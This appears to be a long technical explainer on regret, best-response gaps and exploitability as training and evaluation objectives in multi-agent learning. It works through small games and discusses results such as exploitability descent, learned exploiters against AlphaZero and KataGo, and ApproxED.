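# Regret against a best response as a training objective in multi-agent learning

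## Payoffs, best responses and the gap between them

Multi-agent learning is machine learning in which several agents act in one environment and at least one of them improves its behaviour from experience. What an agent earns depends on the others' behaviour as well as its own. A low score may come from bad play, or from decent play among others with whom nobody could have done better, and we can't tell which from the score alone. One remedy is to compare what the agent earned with what the best possible behaviour would have earned with the same other agents, and to train on the shortfall, usually called regret. Researchers have used versions of regret to train players of small poker games that withstand a strong opponent, and agents that cook in a simulated kitchen with partners they have never met.

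### Games, policies and best responses

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for every way the game can go. It may last one simultaneous move or thousands of steps. Each player follows a policy, a rule that maps what the player has observed to probabilities over its actions. In a one-move game there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just a list of probabilities, such as one third each for rock, paper and scissors.

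The learner is the agent whose policy changes in training and whose performance the score measures. Every other agent is a co-player, called a partner if it shares the learner's goal and an opponent if it does not. The learner's policy is π, the co-players' policies are σ, and u(π, σ) is the learner's expected payoff, averaged over the randomness in the game and in the policies.

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In two-player poker, for example, whatever one player wins the other loses. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not add up to zero, and most situations outside board and card games are general-sum. The difference matters for regret because in a two-player zero-sum game, anything that lowers the opponent's payoff raises the learner's by the same amount, while in a general-sum game it may leave both worse off.

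A best response to σ is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against σ. There can be many of them. Against an opponent that picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every policy averages zero, so every policy is a best response. The payoff of a best response is always a single number, though, and this is the number the learner's payoff falls short of:

gap(π, σ) = [max over π′ of u(π′, σ)] − u(π, σ)

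This is the best-response gap. It is never negative, because the maximum is taken over a set of policies that includes π, and it is zero exactly when π is a best response. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula to define the exploitability of the opponent's policy, which is how much a player could gain by switching to a best response against it. Whether the gap counts as the first player's mistake or the second player's weakness depends on which of them is being trained.

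When every player's gap is zero, no player can gain by changing only their own policy, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. NashConv, the sum of all players' gaps, is a common measure of how far a set of policies is from equilibrium.

### The gaps in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example of a general-sum game. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025), each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

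| Learner, opponent | Payoffs | What best responses would earn | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is the best response to either action, so mutual defection is the game's one Nash equilibrium and the only cell without a gap. Going down the table, the total payoffs are 8, 5, 5 and 2, and the summed gaps are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Training both players to bring the summed gap to zero would therefore steer them to the cell with the lowest total payoff.

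Suppose the learner cooperates with probability p and the opponent with probability q. Cooperating earns the learner 4q on average and defecting earns it 4q + 1, so its expected payoff is 4q + 1 − p. A best response earns 4q + 1. The gap is therefore p whatever the opponent does, even though the learner earns 4 points more against an opponent that always cooperates than against one that always defects.

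### Why the gap often changes nothing

With fixed co-players, a learner trained to minimise regret will behave the same way as one trained to maximise payoff.

Suppose training draws co-players from a fixed distribution. The learner's average gap is the average payoff of the best responses minus the learner's own average payoff. The first term depends on the co-players and the game but not on the learner's policy π, so minimising the average gap selects the same policy as maximising average payoff. The gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves its score fastest, is also the same. In the dilemma above, reducing p by any amount raises the payoff and lowers the gap by that same amount, whatever q is.

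*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) states this equivalence for ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with partners never met in training, and then builds a regret-based method on the cases the equivalence does not cover. The equivalence also matters in practice because finding best responses takes a lot of training. In a simulated cooking game, Villin and colleagues gave each learner at most 40 million steps of experience, and used 10 million more for each set of partners to estimate what a best response would earn. When the distribution of partners is fixed, those extra steps give a better description of the learner's performance but do not change its behaviour.

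So a claim that regret training produces some special behaviour needs to point to whatever breaks the equivalence. There are three candidates.

The weights on the co-players may depend on the gap. Villin and colleagues give one algorithm with a payoff setting, which guards against the lowest payoff, and a regret setting, which guards against the largest gap. Both update the learner in the same way, with a step to increase its payoff against the current mix of co-players. They differ only in how they change the mix. The payoff setting shifts it towards co-players with whom the learner earns little, and the regret setting shifts it towards those with whom the gap is largest. This was enough to produce quite different policies. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine hand-written co-player policies, the payoff setting guaranteed the learner 3.00 points but left a gap as large as 9.00,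 while the regret setting guaranteed only 2.26 points but cut the largest gap to 3.79.

When the partner is also being trained, the best response's payoff changes with the partner's policy. Wang and colleagues give a game in which the partner picks X or Y. If it picks X, the team earns 5 whatever the learner does. If it picks Y, the team earns 1 or 0, depending on the learner. The gap under X is always zero, so a partner trained to maximise the learner's gap picks Y, even though the team can earn at most 1 there. This is different from minimising the team's payoff. If the game had a third option under which the team always earned 0, a payoff-minimising partner could do no better than to pick it. A gap-maximising partner would still pick Y unless the learner already responded to Y perfectly, because the gap under the third option is always zero.

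Or the learner's own policy may move the benchmark, because the co-players react to it.

### Two ways to shrink a gap

A learner can narrow the gap between its own payoff and the best-response payoff by earning more, which is presumably what the designer intended. If its behaviour influences its co-players, it can also narrow the gap by leading them to play in a way that leaves even a best response with a low payoff.

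Suppose a learner plays the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an opponent that gradually comes to match the learner's usual action. A learner that cooperates ends up in mutual cooperation and earns 4 a round, where a best response to that round's opponent would earn 5, so the gap is 1. A learner that defects ends up in mutual defection and earns 1, which is also what a best response would earn, so the gap is 0. Defecting lowers the learner's payoff by 3 points a round, but it closes the gap because it lowers the benchmark by 4. An objective that minimizes the sum of these gaps over rounds therefore ranks the defector higher, while a payoff objective ranks the cooperator much higher.

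In a zero-sum game, a player's goal is to shrink the opponent's gap by lowering the benchmark, which is the payoff of the opponent's best response. In rock-paper-scissors, a best response earns 1 per game against a player who always picks rock and 0 against one who mixes the three actions evenly, so the second player is safer. Lockhart and colleagues train a policy to lower this best-response payoff. They compute a best-responding opponent for the current policy, then adjust the policy to do better against it. Their guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games, and the reasoning does not carry over to games where the opponent's loss benefits no one.

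### Four choices behind every such objective

Much of the confusion about regret comes from using one word for quantities defined by different comparisons. Four decisions determine which quantity is meant.

The gap depends partly on whose payoff is counted, which may be the learner's, an opponent's, or a whole team's. Villin and colleagues average the payoff over all the copies of the learner in a game, which can change the gap substantially. If a learner meets its own copy in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, any change of policy changes both players, and the best shared policy is to cooperate, for a payoff of 4 each. Mutual cooperation then has a gap of 0 and mutual defection a gap of 3, instead of the 1 and 0 given by the ordinary calculation.

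The gap between what the learner earned and the best it could have earned also depends on what is held fixed about the opponent. Suppose the learner plays three rounds against tit-for-tat, a policy that cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last action. The learner cooperates throughout and earns 12. If the opponent's three cooperative actions are held fixed, defecting throughout would have earned 15, so the gap is 3. If the opponent's policy is held fixed instead, it retaliates against defection, and defecting throughout would have earned only 7. The best plan is then to cooperate twice and defect in the last round, which earns 13, so the gap is 1.

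That calculation depends on the comparators, the policies the learner is measured against. If the only comparators are "always cooperate" and "always defect", and tit-for-tat is held fixed, the best comparator earns 12, so the gap is 0. The same play by the same learner has now produced gaps of 3, 1 and 0.

A best response can also rely on information the learner lacks. Wang and colleagues describe two agents who must each fetch one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. A best response to either partner succeeds every time, but a learner that does not know which partner it faces cannot always succeed with both. If the two partners are equally likely, such a learner succeeds at most half the time, so even the best possible one has an average gap of one half.

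In large games, nobody can compute a best response exactly, so another learning algorithm has to approximate one. The measured gap is then too small and can even be negative. In their evaluations, Wang and colleagues raise their estimate of the best response's payoff whenever another policy beats it, which helps but does not guarantee that the estimate is right.

The remaining choice is how to combine gaps across players, rounds or co-players. Suppose one policy has gaps of 0 and 4 with two partners, and another has gaps of 3 and 3. The first has the lower average gap (2 against 3), but the second has the lower worst-case gap (3 against 4). With fixed co-players, minimising the sum or average of the gaps is equivalent to maximising the sum or average of the payoffs. This equivalence does not hold for the worst case, because the partner with the largest gap may not be the one with the lowest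 payoff.

The named objectives differ in these choices. Exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game is half of NashConv. External regret compares what the learner earned with what the best single action would have earned against the actions the co-players took, while policy regret also accounts for how the co-players would have reacted to the alternative. With a partner, the gap in the team's return is called cooperative regret. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest gap over a set of partners is smallest, and some methods also train new partners to make that gap large.

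| Objective | Whose payoff | What stays fixed | Comparators | How gaps combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | Each player's own | The other player's policy | All policies | Sum over both players, halved |
| External regret | The learner's | The co-players' actions, as played | Any single action, repeated | Sum over rounds |
| Policy regret | The learner's | The way the co-players react | Any single action, repeated, or another set of fixed policies | Sum over rounds |
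| Minimax regret over partners | The team's | Each partner's policy | All policies, chosen to suit that partner | Worst case over partners |
| Regret-maximising partners | The team's | The learner's policy, while the partner trains | A best response to the new partner | Maximum over the partner's possible policies |

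## What exploitability guarantees and how it is measured

Exploitability measures how much a policy can lose to an opponent that knows the policy and plays a best response to it. Researchers calculate it by dividing NashConv, the sum of all players' best-response gaps, by the number of players.

Some papers report NashConv and others report exploitability. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, encountered both when they tried to reproduce published results with OpenSpiel, a library of games and learning algorithms. Poker results were sometimes given in thousandths of a blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Anyone who overlooks the difference between NashConv and exploitability may conclude that one algorithm is twice as good as another when the two are equal.

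The choice between summing and averaging the agents' gaps matters more in large populations. *Population-Size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum when the number of agents is finite. For a mean-field game, which models infinitely many identical agents, it uses the gap of one representative agent. If each of 100 taxis could gain 0.1 by changing its route, the sum is 10, while the average and the representative agent's gap are both 0.1. With 200 such taxis, the sum doubles to 20, although no driver has more reason to change route.

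### A worked example

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average score of 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. Any mix of the three scores a weighted average of these numbers, so always playing paper is the best response, and the policy loses an average of 0.25 a round to it.

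If both players use this policy, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25. If one of them switches to an even mix of the three actions, only the other player's policy can still be exploited, so NashConv falls to 0.25 and exploitability to 0.125. Both measures describe a pair of policies. Researchers score a single policy by how far its payoff against a best-responding opponent falls below the value of the game, which is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, so the uneven policy has an exploitability of 0.25 on its own.

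NashConv sums the gaps between each player's best-response payoff and current payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, the current payoffs add up to zero, so NashConv equals what a best response earns against the first policy plus what a best response earns against the second. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that one can therefore compute it without knowing the value of the game, which is in general as hard to find as an optimal policy.

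### What a score of zero guarantees

If a policy in a two-player zero-sum game has zero exploitability, its expected payoff against a best-responding opponent is at least the value of the game. No other opponent can do more damage, so the guarantee holds against anyone, including an opponent who knows every probability in the policy. If the exploitability is 0.1 instead, the guaranteed expected payoff is 0.1 lower.

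This guarantee holds only on average, so an unexploitable poker player can still lose a particular hand, or a hundred in a row. The game's value can also be negative for one player if the rules favour the other seat. If both players play each seat equally often, this advantage cancels out and an unexploitable player does not lose on average.

A second benefit, mentioned less often, is that it does not matter which equilibrium a training run finds in a two-player zero-sum game. Any equilibrium policy for the first player secures at least the value of the game, and any equilibrium policy for the second player stops the first from getting more. If these policies are paired, even from separate training runs, the first player earns exactly the value and neither player can gain by changing policy, so the pair is also an equilibrium.

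Low exploitability does not guarantee large wins against weak players. Mixing rock, paper and scissors evenly has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. An equilibrium policy gains only when the opponent plays actions that are not best responses to it, and every action is a best response to an even mix.

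Poker players do make mistakes that cost them money against an equilibrium policy, so in poker such a policy can win part of what a best response would win. Timbers and colleagues tested this in Leduc poker, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds. They ran CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium in games of this size, until its exploitability was about 0.00001. They then played the resulting policy against a weak agent trained with A2C, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm with no particular tendency towards equilibrium. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 per game, 30% of what a best response would have won. In the bidding game Liar's Dice, the figure was 87%. Timbers and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the equilibrium policy itself rather than to the algorithm that found it.

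A player who wants the remaining 70% has to leave the equilibrium and take a risk. Always playing paper beats the rock player every round, but it loses every round once an opponent notices and switches to scissors. Exploitability measures only that risk, not which opponents the player is likely to face, so it doesn't show whether the risk is worth taking.

### Where the guarantee fails

Outside two-player zero-sum games, one can still calculate NashConv, and it is still zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, but a value of zero no longer implies good performance. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, mutual defection has a NashConv of zero. Defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1 whatever the other player does, but 1 is a poor result in a game where both players could get 4.

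Even that kind of guarantee can disappear in a coordination game. Suppose two players each choose left or right. They get 2 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and nothing if they choose differently. The game has three equilibria: both players choose left, both choose right, or each chooses left with probability 1/3, which gives each player an average payoff of only 2/3. All three have a NashConv of zero, so minimising NashConv gives an algorithm no basis for selecting the equilibrium with a payoff of 2 over the one with a payoff of 2/3.

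Suppose we run the training twice, and one run ends with both players going left and the other with both going right. Each run has a NashConv of 0. But if we pair one player from each run, both get 0, and their NashConv is 3, because the player going left could gain 1 by switching and the player going right could gain 2. Always going left is an equilibrium policy that pays 2 in equilibrium, but it guarantees only 0. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this problem of choosing among equilibria as the extra difficulty in extending its training method from two-player zero-sum games to more general ones.

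Zero-sum payoffs do not prevent this when there are three players. Consider a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays anything. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two, so the payoffs always sum to zero. "Everyone plays heads" is an equilibrium, since anyone who deviates becomes the odd one out and loses 2, and "everyone plays tails" is an equilibrium for the same reason. But if two players learned the first equilibrium and the third player learned the second, the third player loses 2 every round.

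No policy guarantees the third player the equilibrium payoff of 0. If the other two always make the same choice as each other, the third player's best protection is to toss a fair coin, but it is still the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average. With three players, two can act together at the expense of the third, which cannot happen in a two-player game. A test that changes one policy at a time does not measure this risk.

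### Learning the best response

Computing exact exploitability requires an exact best response, which means searching the whole game tree. In Leduc poker this takes 30 microseconds. It is barely feasible in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. It is infeasible in the no-limit version, which has around 10¹⁶⁰, and in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

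Timbers and colleagues therefore learn the best response. They freeze the policy under test, which makes it part of the environment, like the shuffling of the cards. Beating it is then an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem. Their exploiter, called ABR for "approximate best response", combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action by simulating many possible continuations of the game. They add up what the trained exploiter earns from each seat to get an approximate NashConv.

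The exploiter has access to the policy under test during its search, but not to the opponent's hidden cards. Before each simulation, it draws a possible set of hidden cards, with probabilities that follow from the opponent's policy and the bets so far. An exploiter that saw the real cards could win more than any legitimate opponent, which would make the measured exploitability too high.

Apart from luck in the test games, a trained exploiter that plays by the rules can only underestimate exploitability. Exploitability depends on a maximum over all possible opponents, and the exploiter is one of them, so its winnings are a lower bound on the true figure. Large winnings therefore show that the policy has a weakness, but small winnings may mean either that the policy is safe or that the exploiter is bad.

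When the exact answer is available, we can check how much the exploiter misses. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the neural-network version of ABR found between 86% and 97% of the true NashConv. Timbers and colleagues also tested it on three very simple policies in a version of no-limit hold'em with only four betting actions, where they could work out the true figures analytically. They compared it with local best response, an older poker method that looks a short way ahead and judges positions by a hand-written rule. The hold'em figures are in big blinds per game.

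| Policy under test | True NashConv | Found by ABR | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the exploitability of one policy and almost none of the others'. Local best response does well against the player who always calls because its hand-written rule assumes that the opponent always calls. It does badly against the random player because exploiting that player takes several steps of planning. The size of the error therefore depends on how well the exploiter suits the policy, so the error doesn't cancel out when comparing two policies. The three policies keep their correct order in this table, but policies with closer scores might not.

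In some tests, local best response gave a higher estimate of exploitability when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet. An exact best response never does worse with extra options, because it can ignore them, so the local best response estimate must be too low in at least one of the two settings.

Learning a best response is also slow. In Leduc poker, ABR took 150 seconds to do what the exact calculation does in 30 microseconds, about 5 million times as long. Timbers and colleagues recommend ABR only for games where the exact calculation is impossible.

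### Exploiters against AlphaZero

The same team trained its own versions of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and set ABR against them. The chess version was much weaker than the original. Without search, its network could not beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program. With search, it beat level 5 but nothing stronger.

ABR learned to beat the chess agent from 50,000 batches into training, but not the versions from 100,000 batches onwards. Those later agents were probably still quite exploitable, since they could not beat the higher levels of Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues suggest that ABR failed because it started from a random network and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. An exploiter that fails for this reason produces the same low exploitability estimate as one that faces a perfect opponent.

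The Go agent was considerably stronger. Even without search, its network won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. ABR still learned to beat the agent reliably, however much search the agent used, but took longer to find the exploit when the agent searched more.

ABR won by not passing until the board was almost full. When both players then passed, which ends the game, the computer's scoring rules gave ABR the win. Until that point, AlphaZero's network had predicted a certain win for AlphaZero. Human players would have removed the dead stones first and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero, but most Go software does not remove them. Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero had encountered such boards only at the very start of its training and had since lost the ability to predict their outcome.

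The exploit works in the game that AlphaZero trained on, but it is little evidence of how well AlphaZero plays Go as people know it. Exploitability is always measured under the rules as programmed, and the guarantee that comes with a score of zero applies only to those rules.

Exploitability is also a coarse measure in chess and Go. These games have no hidden information, so a player that always makes the same move in the same position either has a losing line or it doesn't. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it succeeds. That amount differs between the two programs, but it depends on the exploiter, and a better learning algorithm might find the obscure line quickly.

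### Exploiters against superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, provides stronger evidence that good players can be highly exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained policies to beat KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The policies win by leading KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders, though they do not play Go well themselves. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

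Amateurs easily beat the attacking policies, according to the 2025 thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. The attacking policies beat KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and can't be ranked by who beats whom. KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents did not predict how badly it would do against the attackers.

Defending against the attack has proved difficult. Wang, Gleave and colleagues report that the main weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained against it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites further attempts, one reported in a Reddit post titled "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now" (a cyclic group is a chain of stones that closes into a ring), and another a proposed defence called ResTNet, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Even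 complete resistance to one known attack would show only that this exploiter no longer works. Measuring how exploitable the repaired program is requires training a new exploiter against it, and the result is again a lower bound.

Training an exploiter takes a lot of computing, since both the KataGo attack and ABR combine reinforcement learning with tree search. The thesis presents a test called MADRID that needs less computing. It searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an exploiter. MADRID can reveal weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't estimate what a best response would earn.

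### How recent papers estimate the benchmark

Researchers who compare training algorithms usually lack the resources to train a very strong exploiter for every policy. *NashPG*, which proposes a gradient method for finding equilibria, is a fairly careful example of how they measure exploitability instead. Yu and colleagues calculate it exactly for four small games, the largest of which has about 27 million information states (situations that a player can tell apart). They train an exploiter for Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em, which each have more than 10²⁰ information states.

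At each checkpoint, a new exploiter trains from scratch for 10,000 updates with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each exploiter has the same network design as the policy it attacks, and every algorithm faces exploiters with the same training budget. The policies train for up to 250,000 updates, 25 times as many. An exploiter has an easier job because its opponent's policy is fixed, but a weakness that takes 50,000 updates to find would not appear in the results. Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but an algorithm can still score well by producing policies whose weaknesses are merely hard to find.

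Yu and colleagues call their figures lower bounds and back them up with 1,024 direct games between NashPG's final policy and each competitor's. NashPG came out ahead in all twelve match-ups, although in two the margin was within one standard deviation of zero. The algorithms ranked in roughly the same order in these games as they did by approximate exploitability, which Yu and colleagues take as some evidence that the approximate scores are informative. This evidence is fairly weak, since KataGo would also have won its matches against ordinary opponents.

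When the agents are partners, researchers judge the learner against a learned best response, and a weak best response makes the learner look better than it is. Suppose a learner earns 120 with some partner and the best possible result with that partner is 200. The gap is 80, and the learner reaches 60% of the best result. If the learned best response earns only 150, the gap appears to be 30 and the learner appears to reach 80%.

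Wang and colleagues use scores of this kind to evaluate ROTATE, their method of training a learner on partners that maximise its gap. For each of the 9 to 13 test partners in a task, they train best responses by reinforcement learning. A score of 1 means the learner matched the best known result with that partner. No learner can score above 1, because they raise the benchmark whenever a policy in the evaluation beats it. But this makes the benchmark depend partly on which policies are compared. Adding a strong new policy can lower the other policies' scores, and if all the policies do badly with some partner, the benchmark may stay too low without anyone noticing.

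During training there was no such correction, and the errors became visible in Asymmetric Advantages, a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen. From the ninth round of training onwards, the measured regret there stayed below zero. True regret is never negative, but the measured value was, because the learner did better with those partners than the policies that were supposed to be best responses to them. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the learner becoming more robust and partly to too little training in each round, since every new partner and its best response start from scratch. They add that this kitchen offers little opportunity to coordinate, so a best response has little to gain.

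Wang and colleagues also checked some of the learned best responses directly. For five partners in another kitchen, Counter Circuit, they separately trained new best responses with twice the training budget. The new ones earned only 0.9 points more on average, so they conclude that their original estimates had no systematic error. But the new best response earned 23.4 points more than the original with one partner and 29.1 points less with another.

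A learned best response can be too weak but never too strong, so these two errors do not cancel out. Whenever the original and new responses to a partner score differently, the lower score is an underestimate. Compared with the better of the two for each partner, the original estimates are almost 7 points too low on average, and they may be even further below the true best responses, which are unknown. A delivered dish is worth 20 points in this game. The highest regrets that Wang and colleagues measured in this kitchen during training were between 25 and 50 points, so for an individual partner the error in the benchmark can be about as large as the regret.

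## Training a policy by minimising exploitability

The exploiters in the previous section attacked policies that had finished training. Researchers can also put the exploiter inside the training process and adjust the policy so that the exploiter wins less. This creates one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the opponent that does the most damage to the current policy, and the outer problem is to find the policy for which that damage is smallest. In a two-player zero-sum game, where the opponent earns −u(π, σ), the learner's task is to

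minimise over π: [max over σ of −u(π, σ)]

The inner maximum changes whenever π does, so in principle the opponent's whole problem needs solving again before every small adjustment to the policy.

### Holding the best response fixed

A small change to the policy affects exploitability by changing what the current best response earns, and it may also change which response is best. If the change is small enough, we can ignore the second effect.

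The rock-paper-scissors policy from the previous section picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns the opponent 0.25, and the next best response, always playing rock, earns 0. If the learner moves 0.01 of probability from rock to scissors, paper earns 0.23 and rock earns 0.01. Paper is still the best response, so the fall in exploitability comes entirely from the learner doing better against paper.

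In games with a continuous range of responses, the best response may shift slightly with every change to the policy. This shift has almost no effect on the opponent's payoff, because the payoff curve is flat at its maximum. The gradient of exploitability can therefore be calculated with the best response held fixed.

Lockhart and colleagues prove a version of this result that also covers ties between best responses. At a tie, exploitability has a kink, and the gradient against any one of the tied responses is one of the slopes that meet there. Following that slope can make another tied response more profitable.

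The argument assumes that the opponent's gain is the learner's loss. In a general-sum game, the opponent's payoff is flat around its best response but the learner's payoff need not be, so even a slight shift in the opponent's behaviour can matter to the learner.

### Exploitability descent

The algorithm that Lockhart and colleagues built on this result, exploitability descent, repeats three steps:

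1. For each player, compute an exact best response to that player's current policy.
2. At every point where the player has to decide, work out what each action would earn against that best response.
3. Raise the probability of the actions that earn more and lower the probability of those that earn less, in proportion to a step size.

Against an opponent who always plays paper, rock scores −1, paper 0 and scissors 1. With a step size of 0.1, the learner adds a tenth of each payoff to the probability of that move, which gives 0.40 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.35 for scissors. This lowers exploitability from 0.25 to 0.10. If a step would make a probability negative, the algorithm moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

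The best response is now rock, because the learner plays more scissors than paper. A second step of 0.1, this time against rock, changes the policy to 0.40, 0.35, 0.25. This removes the weakness against rock but takes too much from scissors, so paper becomes the best response again and exploitability rises to 0.15. A step of 0.03 would have given 0.40, 0.28, 0.32 and lowered exploitability to 0.08.

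| Steps of 0.1 taken | Rock, paper, scissors | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | Paper | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | Rock | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Paper | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | Scissors | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | Rock | 0.10 |

The fourth step produces the same policy as the first. If the step size stays at 0.1, training will cycle through these three policies forever, and exploitability will never fall below 0.05.

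The gradient does not shrink near the minimum here, as it does in many optimisation problems. Whichever action the opponent settles on, one of the learner's actions earns 1 against it and another earns −1, so with a fixed step size each update would be as large as the last, even right beside the even mix. The step size therefore has to shrink. In the convergence proof it is 1/√t at iteration t, so the 100th step is a tenth the size of the first. The steps eventually become too small to overshoot by much, but their sum grows without limit, so the policy can still move as far as it needs to.

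Exploitability can still rise from one iteration to the next, so the guarantee applies to the best policy found so far. That policy is easy to identify because the algorithm already computes best responses. After T iterations, the bound on its exploitability is proportional to 1/√T and to the number of situations the player can face. In rock-paper-scissors the bound is about 13/√T, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 takes about 67,000 iterations. The example above reached that level in three, but the bound covers the worst case.

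Two older methods guarantee only that the average of a player's policies over training approaches equilibrium, not that the final policy does. One is fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past policies. The other is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker games, which the next section covers. Averaging is awkward when the policies are neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

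The convergence guarantee applies to a version that weights each decision by the probability that the opponent's play lets the game reach it. Without the weights, the calculation divides by this probability, which may be zero against a best-responding opponent. Lockhart and colleagues originally claimed that the unweighted version converged too, but withdrew the claim after a correction to a theorem it relied on from another paper. In their experiments, the unweighted version sometimes stopped improving.

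### The link to NashConv

Both players normally train at once, and Lockhart and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games this locally minimises NashConv. The players' current payoffs sum to zero in such games, so NashConv is the sum of what a best response earns against each player. Each term depends on only one player's policy, so if each player reduces their own exploitability, NashConv falls without any coordination.

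In a general-sum game the current payoffs don't cancel, and the lemma fails. In the earlier coordination game, two players get 2 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right and nothing otherwise. If each player goes left with probability 0.4, the best response is to go left, so exploitability descent makes both go left more often until they get 2 each. NashConv rises from 0.24 to 0.67 before falling to zero. Gradient descent on NashConv instead makes the players go left less often, moving them towards the equilibrium in which each goes left a third of the time and gets only 2/3.

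Exploitability descent gives the better result there only because of where it started. If it had started from a probability of 0.3, it would have led both players to go right, for a payoff of 1 each.

### Results in small games

Lockhart and colleagues tested the algorithm on Leduc poker, three-card Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice with one die per player, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for points. Exploitability descent converged about as fast as fictitious play and CFR when the policy stored a separate set of action probabilities for every situation.

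They also trained neural networks, which apply what they learn in one situation to others. These runs were more erratic, but in two of the four games the networks came closer to equilibrium than any table-based method did in the same number of iterations. In Leduc poker, the network reached an exploitability of 0.08 after 100,000 iterations. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a neural-network version of fictitious play, took about a million iterations to reach the same level. The graphs show NashConv, so 0.08 may be twice the exploitability as defined in the previous section.

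That tenfold difference overstates the advantage. NFSP learns from sampled games, while exploitability descent used exact best responses and evaluated the policy in every situation at every iteration. The published curves also show the best result from a search over network sizes, learning rates and other settings. The version tested, which uses the softmax function to convert the network's outputs into probabilities, has no proven bound on its exploitability after a given number of iterations.

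### Learning the response alongside the policy

Exact best responses are available only when the game is small enough to search completely. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) instead trains the responses at the same time as the policy. It is meant for games with continuous actions, such as choosing where to place a guard, which have too many possible responses to list.

Write x for the policies of all the players and y for a set of candidate responses, one per player. Their objective is

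φ(x, y) = sum over players of [payoff after switching to the response in y − current payoff]

The maximum of φ over y is NashConv. Trying to minimise it by adjusting x to lower φ while adjusting y to raise it, both in small steps, can fail even in very simple games. Suppose one player picks a number a, the other picks b, and the second pays the first a × b. The only equilibrium is for both to pick zero, but simultaneous training circles around it indefinitely. The right response reverses whenever a changes sign, so it has to be relearned each time, and a keeps changing in the meantime.

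Martin and Sandholm offer two remedies. One is to learn a response function, a network b with parameters w that takes the current policies as input and produces a response for each player. The updates are

x moves along −∇ₓ φ(x, b(w, x))

w moves along +∇_w φ(x, b(w, x))

where ∇ stands for the gradient. In rock-paper-scissors, such a network could learn to answer too much rock with paper and too much scissors with rock, and its output would switch as soon as the policy changed.

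The drawback is that the response network's input is an entire policy. For two-player Kuhn poker, this is 24 numbers. If the policy is a neural network, the input is all of its parameters, so a policy with a million parameters needs a response network with a million inputs.

The gradient for x also runs through the response function, which causes a subtler problem. With exact best responses this would make no difference, for the reason given earlier. With imperfect ones, training can lower φ by moving the policy to where the response function works badly, and φ alone doesn't show whether exploitability has really fallen.

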